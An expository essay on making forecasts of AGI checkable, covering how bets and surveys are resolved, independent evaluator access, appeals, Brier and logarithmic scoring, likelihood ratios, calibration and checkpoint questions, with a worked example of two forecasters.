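
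### A named panel

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The rules of the bet, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are a good model for a forecast that two sides dispute.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or appoint someone, and the two members choose a third who can represent the middle ground. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. If either man is no longer available, the foundation fills his seat with someone who shares his views, guided by an essay he wrote in 2002.

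The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who serve as controls. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours, so a single trial involves 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human, and all may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

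- at least two of the three judges decide that it is human
- when each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils

The ranking stops the computer from winning just because the judges are generous. Judges who called every candidate human would pass the computer on the first condition, but they would still have to rank the four candidates.

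The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet provide for a final session in 2029. Committee members can call for an earlier session if they raise the money. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule, but only if it turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent. Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question doesn't provide for a final session.

Kurzweil and Kapor's rules have at least one gap. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If it passed one and failed two, both men could claim to have won. They still have time to fix this, and agreeing would be much easier now than after the final session.

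The bet remains open. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The rules have already been useful once. In 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He also expected a long period of dubious claims. The contest had not followed the rules of the bet, so he and Kapor had nothing to dispute.

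The bet between Marcus and Brundage gives its judges more freedom. Under the terms Marcus published, they may decide for themselves how general the successful systems are. They may also have to rule on something AI has never done, since a task can count before anybody has built a system for it. This discretion helps with cases nobody foresaw, but it makes the choice of judges matter more. Kurzweil and Kapor's method, with one judge from each side and a third whom both accept, would suit such a bet well.

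### A vote of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves LEAP's question about AGI to a majority vote of the panel, which has several hundred members. Its size makes it harder for one side to sway. The institute used a similar method in the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, and then misreported the result.

The survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer independently. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average,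 the experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. Critics objected that this left out the words "best match", since reality might resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without being very close to it. The institute accepted this objection. The critics' second, more serious objection was that the panellists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability.

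Two panellists might both write down 30% as the share of the panel they expect to choose "slow", even if one is 51% sure of that figure and the other is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might put the candidate's chance of winning at 70% or 90%, but not at 55%.

The critics also described a panellist who sees a 51% chance of an explosion in AI progress, which everybody would call rapid, and a 49% chance of almost no progress, which nobody would call rapid. This panellist could answer 51%, the average of the two possible votes weighted by their chances, or 100%, the more likely vote. If every panellist had given the average, the result would be the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But that figure mixes uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about how people will describe it. Someone who knew exactly what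 AI could do in 2030 might still answer 30%, because they expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid.

One of the report's authors at first argued that the figures could be read as probabilities once the "best match" wording was restored. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its text to say that the average expert predicts that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

The same author's defence of using later expert opinion as the judge is stronger. No official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid", and the combined opinion of a well-chosen crowd is often better than one person's. Asking people to predict the panel's vote also lets the institute score their answers and reward accurate ones. The question was meant to give a broad picture with little effort, and most of the survey's other questions have ordinary resolution criteria.

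Still, a vote works only if the voters understand the options in roughly the same way. One critic thought the slow scenario was close to AGI, while the author knew of people who thought AI had already reached it in 2025. If people disagree that much about the present, the 2030 vote may reflect how they read the scenarios more than what AI can do. It would be safer to have the panel vote separately on each part of a scenario, such as the eight-hour software jobs.

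The panel also has to exist when the vote is due. The institute planned monthly surveys only through 2028, but its AGI question could stay open until 2100. A forecaster who relies on an expert vote should therefore write down who replaces the panel if it disbands. Some voters should have made no forecast, since a panellist who predicted slow progress may be inclined to see it.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

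A fair and well-informed judge may still have no access to the system. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Outsiders can check the proof without the model, but they can't learn from the proof how well the model would do on freelance projects or how many attempts it needed.

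The alternative is to give an outside evaluator access to the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used such data to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a reader who doubts the estimate can't repeat the analysis and has to decide how far to trust METR. Anthropic later announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based that announcement on what it expects from future models, so the announcement doesn't replace the missing evidence.

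METR has a fairly strong position as an independent evaluator at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

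A delay in publishing the assessor's report could change how a forecast is judged. Suppose an unreleased model meets the criteria in November 2030, and the forecast accepts evidence until 1 July 2031. If the assessor agrees to the developer's request to wait nine months, the report will come out too late to count. To prevent this, the developer and the assessor could agree in advance that the assessor may publish a bare yes or no at any time, since this would give competitors little help. The assessor should also state whether anything in the redacted passages would change a reader's conclusion, and should keep the full evidence so that an appeal panel can examine it in confidence.

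None of this helps if a company lets no outsider examine its best models before the deadline. The judge can then find only that nobody has shown AGI to exist, which is weaker than finding that it doesn't. A forecaster can deal with this by making two claims, for example a 45% chance that a publicly available system will meet the criteria before 2031 and a 60% chance that any system will. Anyone can check the first claim, but the second is closer to what a security ministry needs to know. How reliably the second can be judged depends on how much access assessors have.

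### When the verdict comes years later

Some judges deliberately wait before ruling. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, considers a solution only after a suitable journal or similar outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The wait can be much longer than two years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

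The same rules apply to OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd expects that formal validation could take several years. If a journal published the solution in March 2027, the institute could not consider it before March 2029. A forecast that AI would *win* a Millennium Prize by the end of 2026 will therefore fail. If the forecast was that AI would *solve* a Millennium Prize problem by then, the verdict depends on whether its criteria accept a computer-checked proof. If AI solves a problem in mid-2030, the prize could not come before mid-2032, a year after the forecast's deadline for evidence.

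The institute's caution makes sense for a prize, because asking for the money back would be embarrassing, but a forecaster can usually choose a faster check. For a mathematical proof, a computer could verify the argument, which would rule out faulty steps. Two specialists would also have to confirm that the theorem in the computer file is the same as the original problem, since only people can judge that.

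Many other events have no equivalent of a proof checker. For these, the judges can issue a provisional verdict within a few weeks, based on the evidence available, and a final one after a fixed period. A government that has to act quickly can use the provisional verdict, as long as the forecast makes clear that the verdict may change.

### Ambiguous results and appeals

In 2025 Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, took bets on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers. Some news outlets called it a suit, and others disagreed. The criteria for settling the bets relied on a "consensus of credible reporting" but did not define a suit. By then, trading had exceeded $200 million. On 1 July, after the window had closed, Polymarket added a clarification that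 no such consensus had confirmed that he wore a suit, and the market eventually resolved to "No".

"AGI" is much harder to define than "suit", so forecasts about it are likely to lead to this kind of dispute. Clarifying the criteria after the event is a mistake, because by then everyone knows whom the clarification will help.

Polymarket sends contested questions to the holders of a token called UMA. Each holder's vote counts in proportion to their tokens, and those who vote with the majority earn a reward. This gives them a reason to guess how others will vote instead of reading the criteria. Voters may also have bet on the outcome. In March 2025, one holder with about a quarter of the votes helped decide "Yes" on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own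 clarification but refused to refund the losers.

An appeals procedure for a forecast about 2030 might read:

The judges publish a draft verdict and their evidence by 1 September 2031, or within 60 days of receiving evidence that the event has happened. For the next 30 days, anyone may object by identifying a factual error or a criterion that the judges misapplied. Three other people then decide the verdict by majority. None of them may have worked on the draft, bet on the outcome or published a forecast of it. They apply the criteria as written on the day of the forecast, plus any clarification that the judges published before both the event and the deadline. They may declare the forecast void only if all three agree that the wording supports both verdicts equally well.

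The last sentence is there because whoever is losing has a reason to call the criteria ambiguous, and more forecasters would do so if a void verdict were easy to get. The record should also show how many of a forecaster's claims were voided, since a high number suggests careless wording.

The judges can find many of the ambiguities beforehand by applying the criteria to an existing model every year as a rehearsal. If they had done this with GPT-6 Astra, they would have had to choose between its two ARC-AGI-3 scores years before a verdict depended on the choice.

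## Writing the claim out and listing what counts against it

In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research rewrote Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 so that it could be proved wrong. He wrote that such a system should be able to automate AI research almost completely, automate the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year, and counted unreleased systems. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed 50% for its forecast, while his own estimate was 6%.

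In his version, the forecast fails if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This is much better than the original, but it doesn't specify who judges the result or what happens if AI can do only one of the three.

### The finished claim

Here is a fuller version of "AGI around 2030". The forecaster, Anna, is invented, and so is Ben, a sceptic who disagrees with her.

> 1. Event: one AI system can do the work people are paid to do remotely, at least as well as the people who usually do it.
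> 2. Benchmark: the system gets one attempt at each project in the Remote Labor Index as it stood on 1 December 2026. Each attempt costs no more than the original freelancer's fee.
> 3. Pass mark: judges who do not know who produced the work accept the system's work at least as often as a second freelancer's. Its score on at least 200 similar projects, commissioned after its training ended, is within ten percentage points of its score on the index. Employers in three occupations, drawn at random from a sealed list, then accept its work at least as often as their own staff's.
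> 4. Window and probability: I give a 15% chance that a system able to pass exists before 1 January 2029 (UTC), 50% before 1 January 2031 and 65% before 1 January 2033. The judges accept evidence for six months after each deadline. The system need not be on sale, but someone independent of its developer must run the tests.
> 5. Judges: I choose one, Ben chooses one, and those two choose a third. Three people who had no part in the first verdict hear any appeal.
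> 6. Condition: these probabilities assume that neither event in clause 7 happens. Without that assumption, I give 44% for the 2031 deadline.
> 7. Void clause: every deadline still open becomes void if, before any system has passed, (a) the United States or China enforces, for six months in a row, a legal limit on training compute below what the largest run had already used, or (b) the three developers with the most computing power publicly suspend the training of more capable models for six months.
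> 8. Replacement: if the index closes or its private projects leak before any system has passed, a new sample of at least 200 projects from the same fields replaces it, with a new human comparison. If nobody assembles one in time for a deadline, that deadline is void.

Anna sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would void the claim. She gives the claim a 50% chance of passing without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

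The claim no longer uses the term "AGI", which some readers will regret. Anna's event is easier to achieve than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, so her 50% by the end of 2030 is compatible with the much later dates that its expert panel gave. More importantly, Ben agrees that this event is what they disagree about, and he gives it only a 10% chance by the same date.

The three dates replace the word "around". Subtracting 15% from 65% gives a 50% chance that the first system able to pass appears between the start of 2029 and the end of 2032.

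### The outcome table

Anna and Ben also agree in advance how each awkward case will count.

| What happens | "Before 2031" | "2029 to 2032" |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes in May 2028 | for | against |
| The best system scores 58% by the end of 2032, and second freelancers score 60% | against | against |
| A system that finished training in March 2031 is the first to pass | against | for |
| A system that finished training in November 2030 passes in April 2031 | for | for |
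| A company keeps its system private, and an outside assessor reports in 2030 that it passed | for | for |
| A company says in 2030 that its private system would pass, but no outsider tests it, and no other system passes by the end of 2032 | against | against |
| The index closes in 2029, and a system passes on the new sample in 2030 | for | for |
| The index closes in 2029, and nobody assembles a new sample | void | void |
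| A legal limit on training holds from February to September 2029, with no earlier pass | void | void |
| A system passes in 2030, but GDP and employment hardly change | for | for |

A score just short of passing is the hardest of these to accept as a miss. A gap of two percentage points could easily be chance, so the system may be as good as the freelancers. But Ben could also attribute a pass by two points to chance. The judges should still record a miss, and publish the scores so that readers can see how close it was.

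The last row will annoy anyone who expected AGI to transform the economy, but Anna's claim is only about what AI can do.

The table also covers declarations that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reports that recent research papers had concluded it hadn't. Such an announcement has no bearing on Anna's claim unless somebody runs the tests.

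### Whether a probability can be wrong

Suppose no system passes and the judges record a miss. Anna can point out that she gave this outcome a 50% chance. A forecast of 90% would also have allowed for a miss. If a probability is compatible with every outcome, all this drafting may seem pointless.

A prediction market put the chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare at 75%. When the court upheld the law, a journalist called the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Gardner argued in the Wall Street Journal that a single probabilistic forecast can't be judged this way, since the forecast also implied a 25% chance that the law would be upheld.

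Popper conceded that probability statements are "impervious to strict falsification" (quoted in Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008, *Falsifiability*), a difficulty that threatened his whole account of science. A fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, so somebody who still insists that the coin is fair hasn't contradicted the evidence, although in practice everyone would stop believing them.

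He answered by making this practice a rule of method. Scientists decide to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, and they never attribute a reproducible effect to luck. The rule works well for the pressure of a gas. So many molecules contribute to the pressure that a measurable departure from the predicted value is almost impossible, and a physicist who sees one can repeat the experiment.

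The rule is almost useless for a single forecast of AGI. If a forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date and it didn't arrive, nothing improbable would have happened. If AGI arrived after a sceptic had given it a 0.1% chance, the result would be improbable, but the rule also requires it to be repeated, and nobody can rerun the decade. A looser rule, without the need for repetition, could reject any forecast that gave the actual outcome less than a 1% chance. It would reject the sceptic's forecast, but no forecast between 1% and 99%.

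A second problem is that a claim can be falsifiable and still be worthless. In Olszewski and Sandroni's simplest example, a buyer pays an expert to say which colours of ball are in an urn, and insists that the expert call at least one colour impossible. If there are ten colours, an expert who has never looked inside can pick one at random and will be caught at most one time in ten, whatever the urn contains. They prove that in a much longer test, an ignorant expert can still almost certainly escape refutation by choosing at random among falsifiable theories. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) reply that falsifiability can expose worthless theories if a genuine expert can gather more information. The models are abstract, but pundits use something like this trick. The forecast "AGI will not arrive in March 2029" can be checked, but its author would deserve little credit for being right.

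### Comparing two forecasters

A Bayesian asks how strongly the outcome favours Anna over Ben, rather than trying to refute Anna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong that support is.

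Anna gave a miss a probability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and Ben gave it 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A miss therefore favours Ben by

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8,

and a hit favours Anna by

0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

A hit is stronger evidence than a miss because Ben's forecast was closer to certainty than Anna's. If Anna had said 90%, a hit would have favoured her and a miss would have favoured Ben by the same factor, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

The reader multiplies the ratio by their starting odds to get a degree of trust. If a minister trusted Anna and Ben equally at the start, the odds after a miss would be 1.8 to 1 for Ben, or 64% for him and 36% for her. After a hit, Anna would be at 83%. A minister who started at three to one in Anna's favour would still favour her after a miss, by 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7 to 1. People with different starting odds can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whom to believe.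 Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, think a scientist should report only the ratio and leave the starting odds to the reader.

This also shows why the Supreme Court forecast could be judged to some extent after all. A rival who had put the chance of the law being struck down at 40% would have gained on the market by a factor of 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 when it was upheld. The same calculation works for AI forecasts. Greenblatt reads Anthropic's forecast as a 50% chance, against his own 6%. A miss in July 2027 would favour him by a factor of 0.94 / 0.5, or about 1.9, and a hit would favour Anthropic by 0.5 / 0.06, or about 8. Lifland and his co-authors gave chances from 35% to 65% that AGI would arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, a sceptic who said 5% will gain by a factor of about 1.5 on the author who said 35% and 2.7 on the one who said 65%.

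The method needs exact probabilities. A forecaster who said only "more likely than not" could have meant anything from just over 50% to nearly 100%. A miss would then favour Ben by a factor of at least 1.8, but the exact factor would be unknown.

Comparing forecasters also requires a rival forecast, and the better of two forecasters may still be bad. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, imagine that rain depends on the toss of a fair coin, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. Both are wrong, but a good test should come to favour the first. They require that such a test ignore who the forecasters are, be unlikely to pick the wrong one if the other is right, and let either forecaster come out ahead when something happens that they had thought relatively likely. Essentially only one test, based on the likelihood ratio, meets all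 three requirements. After a miss, it would give Ben 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 64%, the same figure as for the minister who began by trusting both equally. A comparison is often enough for a policy decision, because a government that stops listening to Anna still has to rely on someone else.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty, which makes it easier to compare many people over many claims. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the two most common ones. Let p be the forecaster's probability for the event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. The table uses natural logarithms.

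| Forecast | Brier, miss | Brier, hit | Logarithmic, miss | Logarithmic, hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Anna, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Anna, if she had said 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Anna's score at 50% is the same whether or not the claim comes true, so it can count against her forecast only when compared with Ben's. After a miss, the gap between their logarithmic scores is 0.69 − 0.11, or about 0.59, which is the logarithm of 1.8. After a hit, it is 1.61, the logarithm of 5. The gap is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the two contain the same information, and adding the gaps over several claims is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

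Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they report what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes two lines. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is lowest at p = q. If Anna believed 50% but said 90% to get attention, her expected penalty would rise from 0.25 to 0.41. The simpler penalty |p − y| lacks this property, because someone who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%.

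The two scores can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose one of ten events happens, and one forecaster gave each event 1% while another gave each 30%. Lower is better on both scores. The first forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), but the second has the better average logarithmic score (0.441 against 0.470). The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) found for rare events. If the true chance of an earthquake is 3%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 7%, but its logarithmic penalty is infinite if the earthquake comes. This may matter to people who are sure that AGI won't arrive by 2030 and would forecast 0%. Anna and Ben have to choose the rule in advance, and the logarithmic score suits a case where a confident error would do serious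 harm.

Neither score gives Anna any credit for a system that arrives in January 2031, three weeks late. A third rule, the continuous ranked probability score, avoids this sharp cutoff. It adds up the Brier score for "it has happened by this date" over every date, so a small delay worsens the score only slightly. But the forecaster has to supply a complete distribution of dates, and everyone has to agree on a final date in case the event never happens.

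### What waiting reveals

Each year that passes without AGI strengthens Ben's forecast relative to Anna's, but slowly. Suppose each assumes a constant yearly risk of arrival from January 2027. If Anna's chance of arrival within four years is 50% and Ben's is 10%, the chance of no arrival after t years is 0.5^(t/4) for Anna and 0.9^(t/4) for Ben.

| No arrival by the end of | Chance of this, Anna | Chance of this, Ben | Ratio in Ben's favour |
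|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 84% | 97% | 1.16 |
| 2028 | 71% | 95% | 1.34 |
| 2029 | 59% | 92% | 1.55 |
| 2030 | 50% | 90% | 1.80 |

After two years, half of the whole period, a minister who started with equal trust in the two would have moved only to 57% for Ben. In general, if F(t) is the probability that a forecaster gave to arrival by time t, the ratio in Ben's favour is

(1 − F_Ben(t)) / (1 − F_Anna(t)).

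The formula uses only each side's probability of no arrival so far, so it works for any pattern of risk. In her written claim, Anna gives only a 15% chance of arrival before 2029, because she expects most of the risk to come later. If Ben gives 3%, two years without arrival favour him by a factor of 0.97 / 0.85, or about 1.14. When a forecaster expects a late surge, a long time can therefore pass without much evidence building up against the forecast, and observers who want to learn something sooner need separate predictions for earlier dates.

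An arrival is stronger evidence than a year without one, and how strong depends on its date. If the risk is constant, Anna gives a 15.9% chance to an arrival during 2027 and Ben gives 2.6%, so an arrival that year would favour Anna by a factor of about 6. An arrival during 2030 would favour her by a factor of about 4. The figure of 5 applies if we know only that the arrival happened within the four years.

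### Many claims

Popper's rule becomes useful once a forecaster has made enough claims. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If someone makes ten independent claims at 80%, the chance of exactly k hits is

C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from ten. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 4 gives 0.0064, so a well-calibrated forecaster would have four hits or fewer only about 0.6% of the time. Five or fewer would happen about 3% of the time, and six or fewer about 12%.

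The cut-off has to be a range of results chosen beforehand, because almost any exact result is improbable if there are enough trials. A fair coin tossed a million times has only a 0.08% chance of landing heads exactly 500,000 times, but that result wouldn't suggest the coin is biased. The test is also lenient. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true only 60% of the time would get more than four hits, and so pass, about five times in six.

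Calibration is also fairly easy to fake. Somebody could label eight certainties and two impossibilities as 80% likely and look perfectly calibrated. Kavaler and Smorodinsky review a series of results showing that a charlatan who randomises can pass much more sophisticated calibration tests. The scoring rules help because the 80% labels would get an average Brier score of 0.16, while a forecaster who labelled the certainties 100% and the impossibilities 0% would score zero.

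For AI forecasts, the biggest problem is the assumption that the claims are independent. Claims about AI in mathematics, coding and office work all depend on how fast a few companies acquire chips, how well their training methods work and whether investors keep funding them. Suppose there is a 75% chance that progress is fast and a 25% chance that it is slow. Each of ten claims has a 90% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow, so each still has an 80% chance overall. But the chance that four or fewer come true is about 9%, roughly fifteen times as high as if the claims were independent, because slow progress would make many of them fail together. If all ten depended entirely on the same thing, that chance would be 20%.

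Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows this happening in the other direction. In January its author made ten forecasts of what AI would manage that year. Each of five areas had an easier milestone, given a chance of about 80%, and a harder one, given about 20%. By mid-August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, both among the 80% forecasts. It had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, which was at 20%. Mathematics was well ahead of the author's predictions, games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Overall, the author judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Most of that difference looks like one misjudgement of the general pace, so the early successes should not be counted as separate forecasting errors.

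The forecasts were also hard to score. One gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By then AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to produce the paper alone. The author called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", a judgment that an outcome table would have made unnecessary. The author also used "falsified" to mean that AI had done the task, even for tasks given an 80% chance. The tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and the author notes that this also makes them easier for AI. A list of checkable claims may therefore make AI look better at other tasks than it is.

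Forecasters can share an error too. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The three groups probably agreed so closely because they were all looking at the same trend, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it might have seemed.

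### Stating the revision in advance

No single outcome refutes Anna's forecast, so she could admit a miss and carry on as before. To prevent this, she should say now which outcome would make her revise her view, and by how much.

Her three dates already commit her to part of the answer. If no system able to pass exists before 2031, the chance that one appears in the following two years is

(65% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 30%.

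If she had written 80% for the last date, the same calculation would give 60%. After a miss, she would then be more confident of AGI within two years than she is now of AGI within four. Some forecasters may believe that, but they should have to write it down. If Anna thinks a miss would make her trust her methods less, she should show that by giving a lower figure for 2033.

Greenblatt also said in advance how evidence arriving before the deadline would change his forecast. If by June 2026 AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks that took weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, and put his median at the start of 2031. The first change multiplies the odds by about 2.8, so he must have thought this progress about 2.8 times as likely if powerful AI was coming by early 2027 as if it wasn't. He also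 described what he would conclude from slower progress, and said that Anthropic should admit a miss and revise. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay predicting AGI by 2027, likewise lists the evidence that would reverse each grade.

Today's probability must equal the average of the revised probabilities a forecaster has promised, weighted by how likely each is. If Greenblatt gave the fast outcome a 10% chance and would raise his 6% to 15% in that case, he would have to lower it to 5% in all other cases, since 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. A forecaster who would raise the probability after good news but not lower it after bad news has set it too low today.

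Anna and Ben could add a ninth clause:

> 9. Revision: if the judges record a miss for the 2031 deadline, Anna will say so publicly and lower her probability of a pass before 2033 from 65% to 30%. If they record a hit, Ben will say so publicly and raise his probability that AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI before 2040 from 10% to 40%.

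## Setting checkpoints before the deadline

Anna expects most of the progress to come late, so two years without a pass would barely count against her. To find out sooner whom to trust, she and Ben need a checkpoint, a prediction for an earlier date that follows from her forecast.

Suppose they choose this event: by the end of 2028, an AI system scores at least 50% on 200 freelance projects that clients commissioned after its training ended. Anna has to ask how likely that is if some system is going to pass the full test before 2031, and how likely it is if none will. She says 90% and 40%. She gives the pass itself 50%, so her probability for the checkpoint is

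0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

Ben also says 90% if a pass is coming, but only 20% if it isn't, and he gives the pass 10%. His probability is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%.

The same figures determine what each of them should believe after the checkpoint. If it comes true, for example, Anna's probability of a pass before 2031 becomes 45/65, or 69%.

| Chance of a pass before 2031 | Today | If the checkpoint comes true | If it fails |
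|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 69% | 14% |
| Ben | 10% | 33% | 1% |

Success at the checkpoint would be 2.4 times as likely under Anna's forecast as under Ben's, while failure would be 2.1 times as likely under Ben's as under Anna's. If they only waited for a full pass, two years without one would be 1.14 times as likely under Ben's forecast as under Anna's.

The checkpoint is useful because the two of them disagree about it. By contrast, both would give about a 99% chance that some new model will beat today's best score on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028, so nobody would learn anything from seeing it happen. Forecasters who choose their own checkpoints have a reason to choose near-certain ones like this, so the doubter should assign a probability to each one before the two sides adopt it.

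### Conditional trees

People often don't know which near-term event would change their minds. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the method in *Conditional Trees*.

Each interview started with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Participants gave a probability, then named earlier events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would shift that probability a lot. They could also say that one event would matter only if another had already happened, and this branching gives the method its name. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be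 if it happened and if it didn't.

From these answers the institute calculated how far each question would move a forecaster on average. Here is a simple version for Anna's checkpoint. There is a 65% chance that she moves up by 19 points and a 35% chance that she moves down by 36, so her expected movement is

0.65 × 19 + 0.35 × 36 = 25 points.

Ben's is about 13. An event that would shock everyone scores low on this measure if nobody expects it, because it probably won't happen and so won't change anyone's view.

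The institute compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the institute's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.34% of the maximum possible, and one about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test has excellent rules, but it scored 0.27% because its result would hardly have changed what these forecasters believed about extinction.

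The scores came from only eight people and measure how much they expected to change their forecasts, which may differ from how much they actually will. The method also takes a lot of work, and the institute suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A project on AGI by 2030 could work with a few believers and a few doubters.

The direction of a shift can be surprising too. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first taken away many people's access to money, voting or housing. A reader asked why, since an incident like that might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each such question. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group said that a series of increasingly deadly incidents would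 *lower* their estimate. A checkpoint therefore has to come with a note of whether reaching it would raise or lower the estimate.

A question can also score well for both Anna and Ben but fail to separate their views, if they consider the event equally likely. After the interviews, someone has to compare the probabilities the two sides gave to the event itself and keep the questions where those probabilities are far apart.

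### Anthropic's date, worked backwards

Greenblatt rewrote Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 with a cut-off of July 2027, but he wanted to test it before then. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the months in between, apart from Amodei's remark that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt therefore worked out what would have to happen in those months for the forecast to come true.

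He started from the deadline, March 2027, when AI would have to meet his three criteria by automating AI research, remote scientific work and remote white-collar jobs. It would have to run AI research at least as fast as people could, but it would not have to automate science at every company at once. There would be enough computing power for perhaps a quarter of America's remote white-collar work. He thought it would be easiest to judge whether AI research had been automated, at least for people inside AI companies.

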